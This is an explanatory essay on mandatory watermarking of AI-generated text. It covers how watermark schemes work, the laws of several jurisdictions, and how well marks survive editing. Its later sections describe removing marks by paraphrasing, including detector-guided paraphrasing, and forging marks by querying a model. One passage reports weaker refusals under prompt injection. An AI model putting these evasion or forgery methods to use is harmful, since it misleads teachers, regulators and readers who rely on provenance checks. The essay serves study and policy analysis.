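# Should Watermarking of AI-Generated Text Be Legally Mandatory?

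## How a watermark is put into text and detected

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but anyone with a secret number, called the key, can test for it. Google watermarks text from its Gemini models this way, and Anthropic does the same for Claude models released after 2 August 2026. On that date the EU's AI Act began requiring companies that serve the European market to mark AI-generated content so that a machine can recognise it. Other jurisdictions ask for visible labels, exclude text from their rules or require nothing.

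"Mandatory watermarking" can mean three separate duties. A law can require the provider, the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market, to build an invisible mark into the output. It can require whoever publishes the text to print a visible label for readers. It can also require the provider to offer a watermark detector, so that a teacher or an editor can check a text for the mark. A newspaper can label text that carries no watermark, and a watermark doesn't help a teacher who has no detector. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) appeared before the company had released its detector.

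### Replacing chance with a key

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The capital of Germany is", "Berlin" gets nearly all the probability. After "The weather today is cold and", the model might give "grey" 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%, so the same prompt can produce different words each time it is run.

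Computers produce random numbers with a generator that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long run of random-looking digits. The same seed always gives the same run. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* explains watermarking as choosing that seed with a secret key and the last few words of the text. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The play is as random as before, but someone who knows pi can recognise the source of the moves from a record of the game.

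A provider can add a watermark without retraining the model, because the watermark is applied after the model has calculated its probabilities. Designs differ in how they use the key.

### A list of favoured tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) presents the simplest design to analyse. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into two lists. A share γ of the tokens, say half, goes on a favoured list, and the model is then more likely to pick from that list.

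In the crudest version, the model may use only favoured tokens. Detection is then trivial, since only about half of a human writer's tokens are on the favoured list. But the model cannot write "Barack Obama" when "Obama" is off the list. The softer version adds a fixed amount, δ, to the raw score of every favoured token before the software turns scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, the odds of a favoured token against a token off the list rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If two synonyms each have a probability of 50% and only one is on the list, its probability rises to 88%. If the only sensible word has a probability of 99.9% and is off the list, its probability is still at least 99.3%.

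The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists position by position, counts the favoured tokens g among the T tokens of the text, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the count minus the count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in text written without the key.

If γ = 0.5, a 200-token text would contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 favoured tokens therefore has a z-score of about 4.2, which about one in 90,000 texts written without the key would reach. A 40-token passage with the same 65% share has 26 favoured tokens, 6 more than expected. The standard deviation is about 3.2, so z is only 1.9. About one in 35 human-written passages of that length would score that high by chance, so the score is no basis for accusing a student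 of using AI.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked when z > 4. At this threshold, the detector wrongly flags about one human text in 30,000 (a false positive). They tested the method on roughly 500 passages of 200 tokens that a small open model, OPT-1.3B, wrote from news prompts with δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 favoured tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. It mostly missed passages in which the model had little freedom in choosing tokens, typically because it was reciting something from its training data. When they excluded the quarter of passages in which the model had the least freedom, the detector caught all the rest.

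The false-positive rate is calculated as if each token had an independent chance of being favoured, but repetitive writing breaks that assumption. If the key happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", and a human writes the name thirty times, the detector counts thirty favoured tokens that all result from a single chance event. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this.

### Aaronson's rule

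In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a rule that, unlike the favoured list, does not change the model's probabilities. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to generate a number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate token, then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. OpenAI did not release a watermark at the time.

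Suppose "grey" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "overcast" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.7. The scores are 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.32, and 0.7^(1/0.4), about 0.41, so "overcast" is chosen. An unlikely word can also be chosen, but only if its r is very close to 1. A word with p = 0.05 and r = 0.7 would score less than 0.001.

The exponent 1/p keeps each token's chance of winning at exactly p. For any x between 0 and 1, a token's score r^(1/p) is below x when r is below x^p, which has probability x^p because r is uniform. The probability density of the score at x is therefore p·x^(p−1). The chance that every rival scores below x is x raised to the sum of the rivals' probabilities, or x^(1−p). Multiplying the two gives p·x^(p−1)·x^(1−p) = p, and adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives the token's chance of winning, which is also p.

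To test a text, the detector recalculates r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. In text written without the key, r is random and each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Watermarked text scores higher because the rule favors tokens with high r, and the increase is larger when the model had more plausible tokens to choose from. A token chosen from two equally likely candidates contributes 1.5 on average, so 200 of them would score about 300, seven standard deviations above chance. A token that the model was certain of contributes 1 on average, the same as a token written by a human.

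### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind design behind the watermarks in text from Gemini and Claude. It replaces the single random draw of each token with a knockout tournament among candidate tokens.

Raschka works through a version with three rounds. The key and the preceding tokens determine three digits, each 0 or 1, for each candidate word: "grey" gets 1, 0, 1, "overcast" gets 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" gets 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" gets 1, 0, 0. Three rounds need eight entrants, which the software draws using the model's probabilities, so "grey", at 50%, fills four of the eight places. Entrants compete in pairs, using the first digit in the first round, the second in the second and the third in the final. A 1 beats a 0, and the software breaks ties at random.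 In this example, "cloudy", "overcast" and two copies of "grey" survive the first round, "grey" and "overcast" survive the second, and "grey" wins the final.

The detector regenerates the digits and counts the ones. In this three-round version, text written without the key averages 1.5 ones per token, and watermarked text averages more. Raschka's toy detector flags any text that averages above 2. Working systems use more rounds. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran the public code with nine rounds, the equivalent of 512 entrants.

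SynthID-Text has a distorting mode, which gives up a little quality for a stronger signal, and a non-distorting mode. In the non-distorting mode, the digits give no word an advantage before anyone chooses the key. All eight entrants are equally likely to win at that stage, and each has a 50% chance of being "grey", so the winner also has a 50% chance of being "grey".

Google DeepMind tested the non-distorting mode by sending part of its live Gemini traffic to a watermarked model and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model. The comparison covered about 20 million responses, according to Nature Asia. The thumbs-up rates differed by about 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by about 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, raters who saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side found no difference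 in quality. The live test makes it unlikely that watermarking has an effect ordinary users notice and care about. It is much weaker evidence about errors that users would not spot, such as a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

### Distortion-free and undetectable

In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave the name "distortion-free" to watermarks that leave the distribution of text unchanged. Averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. Aaronson's rule and the non-distorting mode of SynthID-Text both meet this standard for a single choice of token.

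A provider, however, uses only one key or a few, rather than averaging over many. Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance of being the next word, and someone sends the same prompt a thousand times. An unmarked model would choose each word about five hundred times. Under Aaronson's rule, with one key and the same preceding words, the values of r never change, so the same word wins every time. Each reply looks normal on its own, but the repetition across all thousand reveals the watermark.

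*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter standard. It calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even after sending many prompts that it chooses itself. Readers therefore could not notice a loss of quality, because that would let them tell the two apart. The paper's construction relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

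In this construction, the software tracks how improbable the text is as the model writes it, which measures how many random bits went into it. A text with a probability of one in 1,024, for example, took ten bits. Once enough bits have built up, the software uses that stretch of text as the seed for marking what follows. Two replies will almost never share such a stretch, so seeds will almost never repeat. By contrast, Christ and colleagues understood the guarantee of Aaronson's scheme to hold only while no two outputs share a run of words of a certain length.

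Every undetectable watermark is therefore distortion-free, but some distortion-free watermarks are detectable. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) places both Aaronson's scheme and that of Kuditipudi and colleagues in this detectable group. SynthID-Text is also detectable. It stops marking when a run of preceding words recurs, which limits repetition within a text, but in ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, researchers without the key still found the mark on a model they ran themselves. Finding a watermark in a commercial product is harder. Desyatirikov ran the same kind of test on a watermarked Claude model in ten configurations and found nothing. A redesigned test detected a shift in word choice, but the model had refused many of the prompts, and the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance.

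### Does the mark make writing worse?

When Anthropic announced its watermark, the technology writer John Gruber called it a perversion of writing. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no tool should "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to embed clues about where a text came from. Other critics argue that a watermark must make the text worse because it influences the choice of words.

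The argument that a watermark interferes with word choice is sound for a favoured list, which pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have picked less often. The argument mostly fails for a distortion-free mark, because the software was going to draw the word at random anyway and the key only changes where the randomness comes from. A critic could reply that a good writer does not pick words at random, but that objection applies to language models with or without a watermark.

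Two co-chairs of the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content also rejected the objection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) relays their answers, as reported by the news outlet Euractiv. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield said that quality suffers only in very short texts, for which the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed. The exception seems a little odd, since a distortion-free mark should do no more harm to a short text than to a long one. It makes sense if a provider has to strengthen the mark before a detector can find it in so few words.

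The evidence of damage comes mainly from strong watermarks. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) examines medical answers from models with a favoured-list mark. At δ = 5, which multiplies the odds of a favoured token by about 148, terminology became much less precise and reasoning much less efficient, while diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. The share of answers rated as posing a risk of harm rose by 12.8 percentage points in the smallest model and stayed within 2 points of normal in the three larger ones. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) reports that watermarking can also cause factual errors, mainly when the mark is strong or the text long, but states that it is not arguing against watermarks. These results bear on the mandate because the AI Act calls for marks that are robust as well as reliable, which gives providers a reason to make them stronger.

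A September 2026 finding is more awkward for the defenders because it concerns SynthID-Text in its non-distorting mode. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, by Andrea Siposova, reports that the watermark changed how reliably models refused harmful requests and which software tools they called when acting as agents. Refusals were weaker under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the key. Because opposite changes could cancel out in the average, Lasso also counted how often watermarked and unwatermarked runs of the same task disagreed. Blanco's *Watermarking IA* (2026) reports that on Google's open model Gemma-3-27b, disagreement under prompt injection rose from 6.0% to 23.5%, and compliance with harmful requests rose by as much as 12.5 points in the tests. Vaughan-Nichols's *Lasso*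 (2026) adds that six of seven models scored lower with the watermark on one group of tool-calling tasks.

Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result. Disagreement between two runs is weak evidence of harm, because any new source of randomness will flip some close decisions. A net rise in compliance is harder to dismiss. The mechanism is plausible, since the distortion-free guarantee is an average over keys and a single key can give a bad result for a particular prompt. Word substitutions matter more for agents than for prose, because replacing "overcast" with "grey" is harmless but replacing one account number with another is a mistake. On present evidence, the complaint about prose is weak for non-distorting marks, and the question about agents is open.

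### Where the signal runs out

Every design here requires the model to have some freedom in choosing the next token, and the measure of that freedom is called entropy. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", which leaves no choice for a watermark to influence. Factual passages and code contain many such places. One wrong symbol can break a program, though the comments in code can carry a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which a human and a model will finish identically, so no test on the words alone can tell which of them wrote it.

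A watermark is easier to detect in longer text because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With half the vocabulary on the favoured list, a text that is 65% favoured tokens reaches z = 4 at about 180 tokens. If tight constraints on word choice reduce the share to 55%, as they might in code, the text needs 1,600 tokens.

Light proofreading dilutes the signal in the same way. Suppose a model changes one token in ten of a human essay and 65% of its changes land on the favoured list, while the human's own words land there half the time. The overall share is then 51.5%, and the essay would have to be almost 18,000 tokens long, or about 13,000 words, before the detector flagged it, so a corrected essay is in practice unmarked. A negative result therefore does not show that a human wrote the text without help, and it does not rule out the use of another company's model, which would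 have a different key.

A positive result makes it likely that the provider's model was used, but it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Even when Claude only translates a novel that a human wrote in Polish, the English version carries the full watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it.

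## What the laws require, and which of them cover text

The EU, China, South Korea, India and California all have rules on marking AI-generated content. The rules in India and California exclude text, while those in China and South Korea cover it, mainly by requiring notices people can read. Only the EU's rules push providers to put a hidden statistical watermark into plain text, though the article that creates the duty to mark content does not mention watermarks.

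### The EU's duty to mark text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or AI-altered. The marking method has to meet four requirements (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability), but only as far as the technology allows. How much a provider must do depends on the type of content, the cost and the current state of the art. A recital in the Act's preamble gives examples of techniques, including watermarks, provenance metadata stored in a file, and logs of what a model has produced.

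The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) leave the choice of technique to the provider. In principle, a company could log everything its model writes and check suspect texts against the log instead of watermarking. The guidelines treat a mark without a means of detecting it as a breach. The duty also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell there or if people use their system's output there. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model counts as a provider too. It may rely on the model developer's mark, but it remains responsible if the mark is inadequate.

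The duty does not cover all text. The guidelines exclude source code, outputs of a few words, messages that only machines read and certain internal technical documents. The Act also exempts systems to the extent that they help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. This exemption covers correcting grammar, but not summarising a text or rewriting it in a different style.

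The Commission lists AI translations of text among its exempt examples, but *EU AI Act* (2026), a chart of the rules by the law firm Orrick, lists them among the outputs that need a mark. The Commission's wording is the better guide, although it is not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. On that reading, the law does not require the watermark on Claude's English version of the Polish novel. Because the exemption depends on the task, and a chatbot may correct, translate and draft in a single conversation, the simplest course for a provider is to mark everything.

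### The 200-token rule

The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July that the Code adequately covers the legal duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day.

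The drafters believed that no single marking technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. Signatories must therefore normally use two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, including for text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web page file. A chatbot's reply is "free-form" text, which has no file around it to hold metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. Signatories must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The drafters expect this threshold to fall as techniques improve, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising.

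The Code also requires less of plain text in other ways. Orrick interprets its robustness measure as not applying to systems with only one layer of marking. If that is right, a signatory's watermark in a chatbot reply has to work on unedited text, but the Code sets no standard for how much editing it should survive. Article 50(2) would still require robustness as far as feasible. There is also no agreed figure for reliability. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that common benchmarks do not yet exist, so providers will at first rely on their own tests.

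Signatories must also offer a free detector and delete whatever people submit to it as soon as the check is done. For free-form text, however, they may limit access to verified experts. PPC Land lists regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups among these experts, but not teachers or ordinary readers. The drafters allowed the limit because detection is less reliable in plain text, and they meant it to last only until better methods appear. The limit is in tension with the Commission's guidelines, under which people who may come across the content should have a means of checking it. While a provider uses the limit, a parent who receives a suspicious letter from a school cannot run it through that provider's detector.

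Under the Code, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. Each company has its own key, so someone checking a text of unknown origin has to try one detector after another. Freshfields describes the options: a standard access method that sends each query to the right detector, a public signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use, a shared detector run by a consortium, or another equally effective method. The deadline does not bind companies that have not signed the Code.

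### Deadlines, fines and companies outside the Code

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. That grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the Commission's AI Office responsibility for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include Claude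 and Gemini.

A company that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission's guidelines suggest comparing the company's measures with those in the Code (a gap analysis), and warn of more requests for information and for access to its systems. The Commission adds that different national authorities will assess such companies individually. Signing does not prove compliance, but regulators will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may count those commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

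Although the Code is voluntary, these incentives push providers to follow it. A provider could lawfully use logging instead of watermarking, but it would have to persuade a regulator that logging works as well as the method its competitors had adopted. According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and xAI were not on the list.

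### The EU's separate duty to label

Article 50(4) gives a different duty to deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems professionally. They must tell readers when AI has generated or altered a text they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Readers must be able to see the notice without a tool, so the provider's hidden watermark does not fulfill this duty.

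The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly. A newspaper must label an AI summary on its website of an article about a town council's decision, and a weather service must label an AI-written storm warning. An AI-written fantasy novel does not need a label, nor does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Private individuals acting in a personal capacity are exempt, so someone who posts AI-written political claims as a hobby does not have to label them.

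The largest exception covers text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spell-check is not enough. Any substantial AI edit after the editor has signed off cancels the exception. A newspaper that meets these conditions can publish AI-written articles without a label, although the text may still carry the provider's watermark.

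The exception is reasonable if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked a text, but it does little for readers who want to know whether a person wrote the text. It may also be hard to police. According to Freshfields, the Code requires publishers to name the person responsible and document their review process, but not to record each review. An inspector may therefore find no record showing whether an editor read a particular article.

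### China, South Korea, India and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text and rely mainly on visible notices. A chatbot or writing tool must place a notice at the beginning or end of the text, at a suitable point within it, or next to it on the screen. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires the notice to identify the content as generated or synthesised by AI. Providers must also put a hidden label in the metadata of the files they produce. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

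The Chinese rules also bind the platforms that carry the content and the people who post it. Platforms must check files for the hidden label and add a notice for readers when they find one. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask a provider for text without the visible notice. The provider must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to existing laws.

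South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to indicate that AI produced the output. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. The implementing decree accepts either a label that people can read or one that only machines can read, but a business that uses a machine-readable label must also tell the user at least once that AI generated the result. A watermark could therefore serve as the machine-readable label, but the law doesn't require one. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A business that doesn't label its output can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

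India decided against including text. An October 2025 draft covered any artificially created "information" that appeared authentic, which was broad enough to include written articles. The final amendment to India's IT rules, in force since 20 February 2026, covers only audio, visual and audio-visual material that looks or sounds real. Services that let people create such material must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their posts are synthetic and check the answers. A platform that knowingly fails to act can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

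California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, includes systems that produce text in its definition of generative AI, but its marking duties apply only to images, video and audio. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure, give users the option of a visible one and offer a free detection tool. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect in the EU. It also requires large platforms, from 2027, to show users the provenance data in the content they carry.

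A more demanding Californian bill, AB 3211, passed the state Assembly but failed in 2024 without a final vote in the Senate. It would have required providers to put provenance watermarks in synthetic content and make them as hard to remove as possible. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, called an early version unworkable. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the bill after amendments, but by then it dealt with photos, video and audio, so their support does not show that they would have accepted a watermark in text.

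| Jurisdiction | Does it cover text? | Kind of mark | Who must act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Machine-readable mark; visible label on unreviewed public-interest text | Providers; professional publishers | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China | Yes | Visible notice; metadata in files | Providers, platforms and users | Depends on other laws |
| South Korea | Yes | Label for people or for machines | AI businesses | 30 million won |
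| India | No | Label and metadata on audio and visual content | Online services and platforms | Loss of protection from liability |
| California | No | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | $5,000 per violation per day |
| US federal law | No | None | Nobody | None |

### Federal policy in the United States

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to develop watermarks or other provenance tools for audio and visual content, but not for text.

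President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, included text in its definitions of both synthetic content and watermarking, but it did not require companies to mark anything. It directed the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content and to write guidance, and it set out plans for federal agencies to label their own material. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended a programme of research and guidance that might have led to a standard for text, but it did not change any American company's legal duties on watermarking.

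Federal policy has since turned to other matters. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which could threaten laws such as California's. Amore, De Mari Casareto dal Verme and colleagues (2026) describe two later moves. The administration announced a framework for proposed legislation on 20 March 2026, and Executive Order 14409 of 2 June concerns government checks on the most advanced models before release, not the marking of their output.

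### Should the law treat text like images and audio?

Lawmakers who leave text out have a technical reason, since text is harder to mark than images. A 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million colour values, and software can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. A 200-token reply contains only 200 choices of token, and in some places only one token fits. Metadata also helps less with text. Forwarding a photograph may send the whole file, including its provenance note, but copying a paragraph from a Word document into an email transfers only the words.

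Authorship is also harder to define for text than for photographs. People edit photographs with AI too, but writing a text jointly with AI, sentence by sentence, is far more common. A student might write an essay, ask a chatbot to tighten two paragraphs and then rewrite one of them by hand. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether the essay needs a mark depends on whether the AI's changes affected its meaning, style or intent, which no watermark detector can measure. A similar difficulty arose with visible labels. The first draft of the EU Code would have made publishers classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", but Freshfields reports that the final version dropped the classification.

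Recordings and text also differ as evidence. A realistic video appears to record an event, so a fake one is false evidence. A written claim that a minister took a bribe is only as credible as its source, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This difference supports stricter rules for fake recordings, but written deception can still do harm. An email forged in a manager's name can persuade an employee to transfer money because the employee trusts the manager.

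The main argument for including text is scale. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator in its 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them using automated software. Fake comments of that era often repeated the same wording, which helped investigators spot them. A language model can now word every comment differently at very little cost, so a law that covers only images and audio misses a proven way of misleading a government.

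The example also shows the limits of the EU's approach. Many public comments, product reviews and social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so they fall below the Code's 200-token threshold and need no watermark. The threshold has a sound technical basis, but the argument from scale is strongest for these short texts, which watermarks cannot yet cover. A text mandate is more useful for longer writing, such as essays, reports and articles on fake news sites, as long as the watermark is still there when someone checks.

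## Whether watermarks survive editing, forgery and open-weight models

A mandate does not achieve its purpose if people can remove the watermark, forge it or use a model that never adds one. Removal is the most studied of these problems, and it can happen by accident because any editing weakens the watermark.

### How much editing a watermark survives

Rewriting weakens a watermark by replacing words that the key influenced with words that it did not. Suppose half the vocabulary is on the favoured list, a model writes a text with 65% favoured tokens, and rewriting cuts the share to 55%. In a 200-token text, the z-score falls from 4.2 to about 1.4, far below the usual threshold of 4. A 2,000-token text with the same 55% share scores about 4.5, so the detector still flags it. The same degree of rewriting may therefore hide the watermark in a short product review but not in a long report.

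The damage can spread beyond the changed words. If the favoured list depends on one preceding token, replacing a token upsets two positions, its own and the next. If the list depends on four, one replacement can upset five positions, and changing every tenth token disturbs half the text. The design of Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids this because its key does not depend on the preceding words. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) reports that detectors could find this mark in as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits had replaced up to half of them.

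Paraphrasing by another language model is a harder test. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) paraphrased passages of about 300 tokens that carried a favoured-list mark. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it caught 99.8% of the passages before paraphrasing. One round of paraphrasing cut this to 80.7% with a purpose-built paraphrasing model and to 54.6% with a small chat model. After five rounds, the detector caught fewer than 20%. Human raters thought that about 70% of the purpose-built model's paraphrases preserved the content well, so the attack reduced the quality of the text, but not by much.

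Watermarks in longer texts held up better with some designs. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) ran a similar test on texts of more than 1,000 tokens, using a detector that wrongly flagged one human text in a thousand. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 26–38% of texts with an ordinary favoured-list mark, at most 3% of those with a more robust variant, and 71–92% of those with a variant whose lists depended on the sum of three preceding tokens.

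The last figure is a reason for concern about Gemini and Claude, because SynthID-Text also takes its digits from several preceding tokens. Google tells developers that the mark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (August 2026) tests how editing affects a different kind of mark, which a model learns to add when instructed to. It reports results as AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so guessing would give 0.5. All three marks tested scored above 0.99 before editing. Translation into French and back lowered the scores to between 0.93 and 0.98, and three rounds of paraphrasing lowered them to between 0.80 and 0.87. Summarising the text and expanding it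 again was the most damaging edit for two of the marks, and lowered one of them to 0.60. These scores overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds. A detector with an AUC of 0.85 may catch few marked texts at a false-positive rate that a school could accept.

Evaders do even better when they can use a detector. When Sadasivan and colleagues generated several paraphrases and kept the one that scored lowest on the watermark detector, the detection rate fell to 4%. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) describes a paraphraser guided by a detector as it writes. This paraphraser lowered detection rates more than ordinary paraphrasing did for all eight detectors tested, including watermark-based ones. These results support the EU Code's decision to let providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts.

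### What the impossibility results prove

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and AI writing. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. For a detector that judges one text at a time,

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. Better models write more like people, so TV should shrink and detection should become harder. This is a serious problem for style-based detectors but less of one for watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the limit can be close to 1 for a watermarked model, because the watermark separates the model's text from human text. A person will almost never choose 80% favoured tokens by chance. The limit becomes a problem again once an unmarked model has paraphrased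 the text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that investigators often have more than one text. They proved that the number of samples a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV². Halving the distance quadruples the number, but a detector with enough samples can pick up any difference. This result is useful to an investigator with hundreds of posts from a suspected bot account but not to a teacher with one essay, although a longer essay helps for the same reason. The basic proof assumes that a single source, human or machine, wrote all the samples, so an account that mixes the two is harder to judge.

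*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text much worse. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text still answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to any other good answer.

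The proof relies on the detector's low false-positive rate. If the detector rarely flags unmarked text, then only a small share of the good answers to a prompt can carry the mark. An attacker who keeps moving from one good answer to another eventually reaches one that is unrelated to the original and therefore probably unmarked. The meaning may change in the process, which doesn't matter to a student who only needs another essay that would earn the same grade, but limits a propagandist who has a particular message to convey.

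Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three watermarks. For the favoured-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) challenged both assumptions. After hundreds of changes, other models could still match every altered text to the correct one of two originals, so the changes had not moved the texts far enough from their starting points. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a standard accuracy measure against human raters. Watermark removal succeeded in 26% of attempts, but volunteers thought about 60% of the successful results were worse than the originals, so only about 10% of attempts removed the watermark without lowering quality.

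This weakens the practical threat from one method of attack, but it does not refute the theorem or show that watermarks resist plain paraphrasing, which already worked well on short texts in 2023. The study used only ten volunteers and models from early 2025 or earlier. Both teams expected better models to help the attacker, so the 10% figure is more likely to rise than fall.

Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks are still useful, such as for keeping AI text out of training data or making cheating less convenient. A supporter of a mandate can therefore argue that the law only has to catch the careless majority, who paste a chatbot's answer without changing it. This argument is good for homework and mass-produced web articles but poor for organised deception, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to paraphrase. It also assumes that removing a watermark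 takes some effort. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) that even a fairly weak model that adds no watermark can do the rewording. If a website offered this at the press of a button, careless people could remove watermarks too.

### Forging a watermark

A forger puts a provider's watermark on text that the provider's model did not write. The forger might want to blame Google for an abusive message or make an honest writer look like a cheat. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues sent a million queries to a small model to learn which words its watermark favoured after each of 181 common words. A year later, Jovanović and colleagues forged whole texts automatically with far fewer queries.

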